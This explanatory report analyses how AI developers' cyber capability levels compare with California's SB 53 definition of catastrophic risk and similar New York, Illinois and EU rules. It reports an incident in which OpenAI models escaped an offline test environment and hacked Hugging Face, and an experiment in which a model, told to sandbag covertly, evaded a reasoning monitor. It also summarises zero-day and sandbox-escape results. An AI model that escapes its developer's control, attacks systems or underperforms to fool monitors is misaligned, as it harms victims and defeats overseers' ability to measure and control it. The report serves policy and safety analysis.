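# From developers' cyber capability levels to a legal finding of catastrophic cyber risk

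## What the laws ask and what developers measure

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models, grade each model by how far it could help with a cyberattack or carry one out. Each grade, called a capability level, is the developer's own description of what the model can do, and the developer uses it to decide when to add safeguards. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also requires these companies to explain how they assess "catastrophic risk", which it defines using a number of casualties and a sum of money. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 29, 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect at the start of 2026. New York and Illinois have passed laws with nearly the same definition.

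A capability level and a catastrophic risk assessment are different findings, even when they appear in the same document. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports the model's safety tests. This was the first launch at which OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity. High is the lower of the two cyber levels, below Critical, in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. Roughly, a High model removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but the model had passed the company's thresholds on three cyber tests. Because OpenAI could not rule out High, it applied that level as a precaution.

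Under SB 53, a developer of OpenAI's size must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new frontier model. The High designation is not a substitute for that summary. Even if GPT-5.3-Codex was High, someone would still have to work out who could access the capability, whether attacks would succeed against networks that defenders were monitoring, how much damage a successful attack would do, and how much of that damage OpenAI's safeguards would prevent. A model below High could still pose a catastrophic risk by escaping its developer's control, because SB 53's definition includes harm of that kind and sets no minimum level of hacking skill.

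### SB 53's definition, clause by clause

Section 22757.11(c) of California's Business and Professions Code defines catastrophic risk. The online archive AGORA reproduces the enacted text in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The definition has several conditions, and a risk must meet all of them.

It opens with "a foreseeable and material risk". The Act does not define either adjective or set a minimum probability, so a developer cannot look up whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough. How a court might interpret the words is a separate question. The risk itself must be foreseeable and material, but nobody has to have suffered harm yet.

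The risk must be that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model "will materially contribute" to the harm. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Because development and storage count, a model can pose a catastrophic risk before any customer has used it. The model's contribution must be material, but the risk can still meet the definition if a human attacker or a negligent victim shares responsibility for the harm.

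The harm must also leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or cause property damage and losses above $1 billion. Harm above either threshold is statutory-scale harm. Summaries of the law often leave out the injured. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes to comply with SB 53, refers to "greater than 50 fatalities", and the synopsis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) uses "more than 50 deaths". The omission matters for cyberattacks because an attack on a hospital network or an industrial plant could seriously injure many more people than it killed. The Act does not define "serious injury".

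Property may be tangible or intangible under the Act, but a separate section excludes "loss of value of equity", so a fall in the victim's share price does not count toward the $1 billion figure. The Act does not mention lost sales or the cost of rebuilding systems, so anyone comparing a cyberattack's cost with that figure must first decide whether to include them.

All the harm must arise from "a single incident". A thousand unrelated ransomware attacks that together cost $2 billion would not obviously qualify. Malicious code that spreads from one company to the next is harder to classify, because the Act has no rule for where one incident stops and another starts.

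The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engaging in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

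Under the Act, a model's assistance to a human is enough for weapons, but for cyberattacks the model itself must engage in the conduct without meaningful supervision. The cyberattack clause therefore seems not to cover a criminal gang that steers a model through a break-in step by step, however much the model helps. It may well cover a gang that gives the model a list of targets and leaves it unsupervised. The Act does not define "cyberattack" either.

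The July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face shows how these conditions work together. OpenAI models broke out of an offline test environment, reached the internet and hacked into the company. That looks like both a cyberattack without human supervision and an escape from the developer's control. Yet Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover the attack. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the term covers only harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, death or bodily injury caused by loss of control of the model or by its theft or tampering with it, and deception of the developer that demonstrably raises catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures no one and causes modest losses does not become reportable merely because no human directed it.

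California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16, 2026. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleged a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Even if a court agrees that the attack was foreseeable, it would not follow that a billion dollars of damage was foreseeable.

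California may widen the reporting duty. In September, Newsom told state agencies to propose rules for "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On November 18, the state published broad recommendations for new legislation (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

The definition has three exclusions. One covers lawful activity of the federal government. Another covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, which largely restates the contribution requirement. The exclusion most relevant to cyber covers information that a model outputs if the same information is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source "other than a foundation model". An example is a published description of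 a software flaw. This exclusion probably has little effect on attacks that the model carries out itself, which are hard to describe as information that it outputs. A developer also cannot invoke it by showing that another developer's chatbot gives the same information.

An earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately. The Assembly committee's staff recorded that amendments merged that definition into "catastrophic risk". The enacted law therefore has no category of dangerous capability that a level such as High could match, and capabilities matter under it only because of the risk they might pose.

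### Where a developer needs the inference

Four narrow duties in SB 53 involve inferring catastrophic risk from a model's capabilities. The law does not require developers to declare whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, and it contains no general ban on releasing one that does.

The duty closest to developers' own practice concerns the published framework, in which a large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for deciding whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The thresholds may be tiered. Because the test is only whether the capabilities "could" pose such a risk, a capability level can plausibly meet it without any estimate of likely damage. The Assembly committee's staff stressed that the bill does not prescribe particular standards for these disclosures;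 developers must explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage the risks.

OpenAI has three cyber tiers, and the middle one is worded much like High. It describes the tests behind its tiers as proxies and warns that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk" from the legal one. A developer can also change its thresholds if it publishes any material revision within 30 days and gives a justification. OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

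The developer must also comply with what it has published, so a capability level can have legal consequences without any finding about catastrophic risk. Fortune (2026) reported that, days after the GPT-5.3-Codex launch, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. The group argued that the High designation required safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before deployment. OpenAI rejected the group's reading of the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The dispute was about what OpenAI had promised to do at High, so the group did not have to show that fifty people were in danger.

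Each time a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. This duty is partly circular because it covers only assessments "conducted pursuant to" the developer's own framework. If the framework equates assessing catastrophic risk with checking capability tiers, the summary may contain only "we treat this model as High", with nothing about casualties or property damage unless the developer has chosen to go further.

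A separate duty covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A developer cannot simply reuse its reasoning about a public release, because internal use involves no outside customers to screen or ban, and the danger comes mainly from what the model does on its own or what an insider does with it.

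Finally, no frontier developer, large or small, may make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models. A large developer also may not mislead about its compliance with its framework. Neither ban covers statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A loose inference from capability level to catastrophic risk could harm a developer most under the first ban. A company would be claiming more than it had measured if it announced a catastrophic risk solely because its model was designated High, or denied any such risk because its model fell short of Critical. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under these provisions.

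### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's law has the same definition as California's, including the exclusions. The definition appears in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which replaced the version that the legislature passed in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The duties also match closely, but a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each item, while a California framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" it. According to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules.

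Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition "virtually identical" to the other two. Most of the Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The framework duty and a requirement for independent audits start a year later, according to the bill text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

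The European Union's AI Act instead uses the term "systemic risk", which it ties to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and to significant effects on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no threshold for casualties or monetary damage. OpenAI uses one framework document for both the AI Act and SB 53. The document covers cyber offense, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the last of which has no counterpart among the kinds of conduct in SB 53.

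### From a capability to a finding

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with a model than with a stated baseline without it. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and a more recent baseline could give a smaller uplift. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, its first model at that level, because with suitable tools and access the model can find zero-days and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems.

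Inherent risk is the risk a model poses without safeguards, and residual risk is what remains with safeguards in place. Capability levels describe something close to inherent risk. SB 53's definition does not specify which kind it means, although a risk that a developer's actual deployment "will" contribute to harm is most naturally read as residual.

The argument starts with the capability itself and with how sure the developer is of it. It then has to establish that attackers, or the model acting alone, would succeed against real and defended systems, and that a success would do statutory-scale harm. As a first approximation,

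expected statutory-scale incidents per year = N × p × t

where N is the number of serious attempts in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and t is the tail probability, here the chance that a successful attack causes harm above the legal numbers. A capability level is mainly evidence about p. If a new model doubles p, it doubles the expected number of incidents, but the product may still be tiny or already alarming, depending on N and t, which no test of the model measures. The factors are not independent either, since a more capable attacker may choose bigger targets and so raise t. Safeguards come next, because they can lower both N and p, and so does the question of what attackers could do anyway with some other model.

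Even with a good estimate of the remaining risk, someone has to decide whether it amounts to a "foreseeable and material risk" under the statute, and whether the incident in question involves the kind of conduct the statute covers. Someone at the developer makes these decisions first. A state official or a court may later have to judge the same evidence.

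## How developers assign a cyber capability level

Before testing a model, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe what a model would have to be able to do to reach each cyber level. These descriptions contain no test scores. Staff then run scored tests, and a group within the company judges whether the model fits the description. The resulting level's value as evidence depends on which tests the company ran and how strongly the results support that level.

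### What the levels mean

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the High and Critical levels. A High model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI's two examples are automating a whole operation against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with decent protection) and automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" (flaws that would be useful in a real attack).

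A Critical model must meet at least one of two conditions. The first is that, when equipped with tools, it can find zero-days and build working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is that it can plan a new kind of attack on "hardened targets" and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

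OpenAI expects a model rated High to increase the volume of attacks that already happen. It reserves Critical for a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". Both definitions are open to interpretation because OpenAI does not say how many systems count as "many" or how much protection makes a system "hardened".

Google DeepMind has only one critical capability level (CCL) for cyber, Cyber uplift level 1. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The harm must be beyond what attackers could cause without generative AI. The definition does not mention any particular feat, such as finding zero-days, so a model could reach the level by making familiar attacks much cheaper. An impressive new skill might not be enough if it did not make serious attacks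 easier. In April 2026, Google added lower "tracked capability levels" for some other dangers, including biological weapons, but not for cyberattacks.

The table below gives the levels of four more companies as of January 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members include all four companies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic rewrote its policy in late February 2026, so its row describes the older version.

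| Company | Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Single level | Give a moderately skilled attacker material help, beyond public research and tools, in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Cyber Operations | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Meta | Cyber 1 | Break into a large, well-protected corporate network from start to finish |
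| Meta | Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, secure software before defenders can patch them |
| Meta | Cyber 3 | Cause widespread economic damage through fraud and scams at scale |
| Microsoft | High | Give attackers of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft | Critical | Help a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major flaws, or enable a well-resourced expert to attack hardened targets in new ways |

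Microsoft also has Low and Medium levels for models that offer less help. Its High and Critical levels differ from OpenAI's. Microsoft's High depends on the attacker's skill, which OpenAI's definition of High does not include. Microsoft's Critical can apply to a model that assists a person throughout an attack, whereas a model at OpenAI's Critical works almost entirely alone. Models from different companies may therefore have the same label but different abilities.

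The Forum found that most companies' levels concern a model's ability either to help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or to carry out complete attacks without human intervention. Companies often require the help to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but they have not agreed on what those words mean. They also have not agreed on what counts as state-of-the-art security, although several levels depend on whether a model can defeat it.

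Companies could instead set thresholds for risk itself, based on the likelihood and severity of harm. That would be closer to the question in SB 53. But according to the Forum, future risks are too complex and uncertain to estimate reliably, and capabilities are easier to measure.

### From threat model to decision

A developer starts with a threat model, an account of who might misuse a model, what they might attack and which steps AI would make easier. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's staff studied at least ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware attacks, espionage and self-spreading worms. The staff divided each attack into seven phases, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's final aim. One or two experts estimated the cost of each phase, and the staff estimated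 how much of it AI could foreseeably automate.

If phase i costs cᵢ and AI can automate a share aᵢ of it, the attacker saves roughly the sum of aᵢ × cᵢ over the seven phases. A model that automates a third of an expensive phase may therefore matter more than one that automates all of a cheap phase. Because there were only one or two experts for each attack, the estimates are probably more useful for identifying the phases that hold attackers back than for calculating what an attack costs.

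OpenAI also bases its cyber levels on a threat model, which its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reviews and approves. The company sets levels only for dangers it can measure. It has no level for long-range autonomy, its term for the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI studies that ability but says the threat model is not yet mature enough for a level. However, autonomy is part of its definition of the Critical level in cyber.

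Automated tests come next. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which a model may have reached a capability level. Testers try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could, so they use its highest settings, give it the best tools available and test a version that almost never refuses harmful requests. OpenAI still regards the results as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to improve a model's performance after its release.

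Many of these tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The Forum points out that the model has a clear objective, which a real attacker may lack, and that it may have seen published solutions during training. Cyber ranges simulate larger networks but may have no defenders. Controlled trials measure uplift directly by comparing people working with and without a model. But in most of the tests that OpenAI and Google DeepMind report, the model works alone. Google DeepMind's cyber level is about uplift, and the company describes its tests as a proxy for it.

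Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold slightly below the CCL. The company does not fully assess every version of a model, so the threshold is meant to warn staff if a model could reach the CCL before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the threshold, staff assess how close it is to the CCL, consult experts as needed and plan a response. If they conclude that the model is still far from the CCL and that the risk is acceptable, they may move the threshold.

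Both companies use human judgment as well as automated scores to assign a level. Cybersecurity experts at Google DeepMind review the results before the company decides whether a model has reached the CCL. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives the scores in a document called a Capabilities Report. The group can find that the model has reached a level, find that it has not, or request a "deep dive", in which experts probe the model by hand or outside organizations test it.

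The group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and makes what OpenAI calls a holistic judgment. No published formula converts scores into a level, so two competent groups could assign different levels based on the same scores. The Forum also recommends using several kinds of evidence, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows exactly which combination is enough.

### Why a low score can settle more than a high one

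If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude without further assessment that it is neither High nor Critical. Scores above a threshold indicate only that the model may have reached the corresponding level.

The tests cover only some of the skills a High model would need. If a model cannot exploit a known flaw in a practice system, it is unlikely to automate attacks on real companies. Even if it can exploit the flaw, it might still fail at those attacks, for example because it cannot stay hidden or link many steps together.

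An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that, before testing, experts put the chance that a model is High at 30%. A High model would pass the test 95% of the time, and a model below High would pass 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

P(High given a pass) = (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 50%

P(High given a fail) = (0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 3%

The experts remain almost evenly divided after a model passes, but a fail leaves them little doubt. A pass becomes even less informative as weaker models start to pass too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company no longer uses an internal set of capture-the-flag challenges or a public benchmark called CVE-Bench to assess the High level, because both had become saturated. Models now score so well on them that the results no longer distinguish one model from another.

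A low score can rule out a capability level only if the model showed what it could do, and a model may score badly because it refuses to answer. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63%, below the indicative threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. The lower score may therefore reflect Astra's refusals rather than a lack of knowledge.

A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. An automated monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra deliberately got wrong. The monitor caught nearly all such answers from Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. The experiment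 weakens the case for treating a low score as proof of inability, although it does not show that Astra sandbags without instructions. In the invented example, if refusals or sandbagging cut a High model's pass rate from 95% to 60%, a model that failed would have a 22% chance of being High, instead of 3%.

### Three findings behind similar statements

When a company or news outlet links a model to a cyber level, the statement may rest on any of these findings:

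- the developer has concluded that the model has the capability;
- the developer cannot rule out that the model has it, and applies the level as a precaution;
- the model has crossed an alert threshold, which means that the level may be near.

News reports can blur the difference between a model approaching a capability level and a developer being unable to rule out that the model has reached it. On August 18, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described Astra as having "neared" a critical cyber threshold, which suggests that the model was still below it. OpenAI had said that it could not rule out that Astra was already there. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) was more precise, reporting that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical.

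A company's wording can also obscure why a model received its level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. That statement does not distinguish models that had shown High capability from those that, like GPT-5.3-Codex, had received the level as a precaution.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the alert threshold

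In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had crossed the cyber alert threshold but not reached the CCL. The company based this finding on two sets of challenges it developed with an outside partner.

The older set has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard for an experienced cybersecurity professional. Each tests a single task that can hold attackers back, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. In two of the 11, it found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts read the records of those attempts, judged that the model could probably have solved both properly, and counted them as solved.

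The newer set has challenges that simulate complete attacks. A model might have to study a network, exploit a flaw, explore further and then exploit another flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 challenges.

Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model has a chance s of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the challenge within k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^k. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts would have about a 10% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts, but an 87% chance in 200. The 11 solved challenges therefore show what Gemini 3 Pro could do with repeated attempts, but little about how reliably it could do it.

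The generous scoring makes the zero on the newer set more convincing, but the strength of that result also depends on the number of attempts. After 200 failures on a challenge, one can be 95% confident that the model's success rate on it is below about 1.5%, whereas after 10 failures the upper limit is about 26%. Google also described the results on the newer set as preliminary, even though it relied on them to conclude that the model was below the CCL.

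Google also commissioned outside tests. The testers found that Gemini 3 Pro did some well-defined tasks faster than people but still struggled with hard ones. Google considered these findings consistent with its own results.

Crossing the alert threshold is thus evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was good at separate steps of an attack, but Google found that it had not reached the CCL. Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the same threshold earlier, and the next generation still fell short of the CCL, so the alert did not mean that the CCL was only months away. These results are for a model from late 2025, so they are poor evidence about what Google's newer models can do.

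### Precautionary designations

GPT-5.3-Codex passed OpenAI's thresholds on three cyber tests, but the company treated it as High only as a precaution because of the asymmetry between high and low scores. Passing the tests eliminated the easiest reason to place the model below High, but it did not prove that the model could remove the bottlenecks in OpenAI's definition of that level.

Google DeepMind uses a similar category. When it decides whether a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), it leaves a safety margin because its tests and threat models have limits. If the evidence cannot exclude that the model has reached the CCL, it designates the model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly.

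A precautionary designation shows that the developer thinks its model may have reached a capability level and takes that possibility seriously enough to accept the burden of extra safeguards, but not how likely the developer thinks it is. "Cannot rule out" could describe a 10% chance or a 70% chance, and neither OpenAI nor Google attaches a number to the phrase. A cautious company with poor tests might also use it more often than a less cautious company with better tests, even if their models were equally capable.

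Later evidence can resolve the doubt in either direction. Google initially could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but further analysis confirmed that it had not. On August 7, 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. OpenAI designated the model Critical on September 1, after 25 days of not knowing whether it met the threshold.

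### The evidence that Astra is Critical

OpenAI based the September designation on automated benchmarks and expert-led tests. The best-known result is a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome.

For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the bug and the fix that developers later made. It then has five attempts to build an exploit. ExploitBench tracks 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. If any attempt runs such code, the model earns full credit for that flaw; otherwise, its credit is the number of different signs it produced across the five attempts, divided by 16. The final score is the average over all 41 flaws. Astra's 100% therefore means that it ran code of the attacker's choice at least once for every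 flaw, though some attempts may have failed.

OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because Astra could have learned about old flaws during training. In one case, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. The benchmark also tests V8 separately from the rest of the browser. It gives the model a known flaw, so even a perfect score without contamination would not show that a model could discover zero-days, which the first condition for Critical requires.

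To reduce the contamination problem, OpenAI assembled 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the end of Astra's training data. Astra gained control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and produced much less text. With only 20 flaws, each one changes the success rate by five percentage points, so small differences between models would mean little. More importantly, Astra found two zero-days during these tests and used them in its exploits, which OpenAI had not set out to measure. OpenAI said it was reporting both to the software's maintainers.

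ExploitGym covers a wider range of software, with 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system. Models get no credit for partial progress, and an automated judge checks that they exploited the intended flaw. Astra also outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this benchmark.

SRE-Bench tests whether a model can reverse engineer a program, which means working out how it functions without seeing its source code. Its designers wrote the programs privately so that models could not have seen them in training. Given four attempts at each task, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. But the 262 tasks come from only 19 original programs, so they provide less independent evidence than 262 unrelated tasks would. Defenders also use reverse engineering to analyze malicious software.

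The expert-led assessments give more direct evidence about the Critical level. OpenAI's testers gave Astra a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, the model found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protective barriers and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to full control of the machine. The security company Irregular also tested the model for OpenAI.

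This is strong evidence that Astra can find zero-days in well-protected software and turn them into working attacks. It is much harder to dismiss than a high benchmark score because nobody could have published the solutions. But OpenAI's definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems, and the expert-led results that the company described on September 1 concern only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to infer that the ability would extend to other software, which is plausible because browsers and operating systems are among the most closely examined programs.

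The definition also requires the model to work "without human intervention", while OpenAI summarized its finding on September 1 as the ability to work "without a person guiding each step". A model could satisfy the second description even if a person chose the target, set up the tools and stepped in occasionally. OpenAI needed to show only one of the two conditions for Critical, and the evidence in its announcement mainly concerns zero-days. The designation therefore does not prove that Astra also meets the other condition, planning and carrying out a complete attack in a new way from a broad goal.

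OpenAI's definition of Critical may change when the company rewrites its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Its September 3 system card for Astra still used the two conditions from 2025. If OpenAI changes those conditions, a later model could be rated Critical without the abilities that earned Astra that level, or could have those abilities and be rated differently.

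## Where the capability levels and the legal definition differ

GPT-6 Astra received its Critical designation for what it could do to a browser and an operating system. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, concerns deaths, injuries and property losses. The table compares OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cyber levels with that definition, including its clause on cyberattacks.

| | SB 53 | OpenAI's High | OpenAI's Critical | Google DeepMind's CCL |
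|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Same as High | "Severe scale", with no number |
| Who acts | The model, without meaningful human oversight | Human attackers with the model's help, or the model | Mainly the model | Human attackers with the model's help |
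| One incident or many | One | Mainly many | One or many | Unclear |
| Baseline | None for attacks | No date in the level itself; 2021 tools for choosing which dangers to track | Same as High | A world without generative AI |
| Ability or risk | Risk | Ability | Ability | Ability, described partly by the harm expected from it |

The harm figures for High and Critical come from OpenAI's explanation of what its levels are for. The level definitions do not mention casualties or money.

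### Size of harm

OpenAI built its levels around "severe harm", which a footnote in the Preparedness Framework defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety measures also address many smaller harms.

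If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the ratios to SB 53's numbers are

2,000 people / 50 people = 40

$200 billion / $1 billion = 200

Severe harm therefore starts at about 40 times the law's casualty threshold and 200 times its financial threshold. Even if severe harm started at 1,000 casualties and $100 billion, the ratios would be 20 and 100. The gap is wider for financial losses, which are the main harm from most cyberattacks.

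The two dollar figures measure slightly different things. Economic damage can include lost production and sales, while SB 53 counts damage to property and loss of property. But property losses would exceed $1 billion if they made up just over 0.5% of a $200 billion disaster, so nearly any cyberattack that caused severe harm would probably meet the law's size threshold.

Google DeepMind's level refers to harm at "severe scale", but version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework doesn't quantify that phrase. The glossary Google added in this version describes critical capability levels in terms of "severe harm" and the lower tracked levels in terms of "significant but not severe" harm, without defining either adjective. Nobody outside the company can therefore work out a ratio for Google, or tell whether a $1 billion attack would be severe, significant or neither.

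OpenAI's levels are based on much larger harms than SB 53's definition is, so a model below High may still pose a catastrophic risk under the law. Suppose, using invented numbers, that over a year such a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to an incident that costs more than $200 billion, and a 1 in 100 chance for one that costs more than $1 billion. OpenAI could reasonably decide that the model adds little risk of severe harm, but a 1% chance of a billion-dollar incident might still be "material" under SB 53.

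OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as cybersecurity. Because that claim was about the larger scale of harm, someone who accepted it would still have had to ask separately whether the models posed a risk of a billion dollars in damage.

Google's rules create a similar gap. The company treats a model that has reached none of its levels as an acceptable risk, because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. The lower tracked level for biological weapons partly supports that reasoning. Google has no lower level for cyberattacks, so a model just short of the CCL counts as an acceptable risk even though no threshold covers cyber harm that is significant but not severe.

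It may seem that a level built for larger harm must at least settle the question about smaller harm. Every incident that costs more than $200 billion also costs more than $1 billion, so

P(damage above $1 billion) ≥ P(damage above $200 billion)

This gives a minimum probability for the smaller harm, but that minimum may be tiny. Suppose a High model raises the yearly chance of a $200 billion incident from one in a million to one in 100,000. A developer could fairly call this tenfold increase significant. For SB 53, though, it shows only that the yearly chance of a billion-dollar incident is at least one in 100,000. The true chance may be far higher, but to find out, the developer would need evidence about the damage that attacks cause.

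Routine updates to California law are unlikely to bring the two scales closer together. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". That list does not include "catastrophic risk", so the numbers in its definition will probably stay the same unless legislators change them on their own initiative.

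### Who carries out the attack

SB 53's cyber clause covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The clause is narrower than the legislature's findings, which mention catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and give "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as an example.

A model can meet OpenAI's description of High in two ways, and the label does not show which one applies. A model that automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws qualifies even when a human attacker chooses every target and launches every attack. A model that automates whole operations also qualifies, and this capability is closer to the one in the legal clause.

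Google DeepMind's cyber level is in the misuse part of its framework, and Google defines misuse as the risk of "threat actors" using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm. A model that attacked someone on its own initiative would fall under the misalignment part. The level tracked there concerns whether a model is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its situation, to undermine human control, and it does not measure hacking skill. Google would therefore have to combine evidence from both parts to judge how likely an autonomous cyberattack is.

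Critical fits SB 53's cyber clause better, because both of its conditions describe a model that works largely alone. But a model's ability to work alone does not show that anyone will let it, or that it would attack without being told to. OpenAI's explanation of the danger at Critical refers to "catastrophe from unilateral actors, hacking military or industrial systems", which includes people who use the model as a weapon. Whether such an attack falls within the clause would depend on how closely those people supervised the model.

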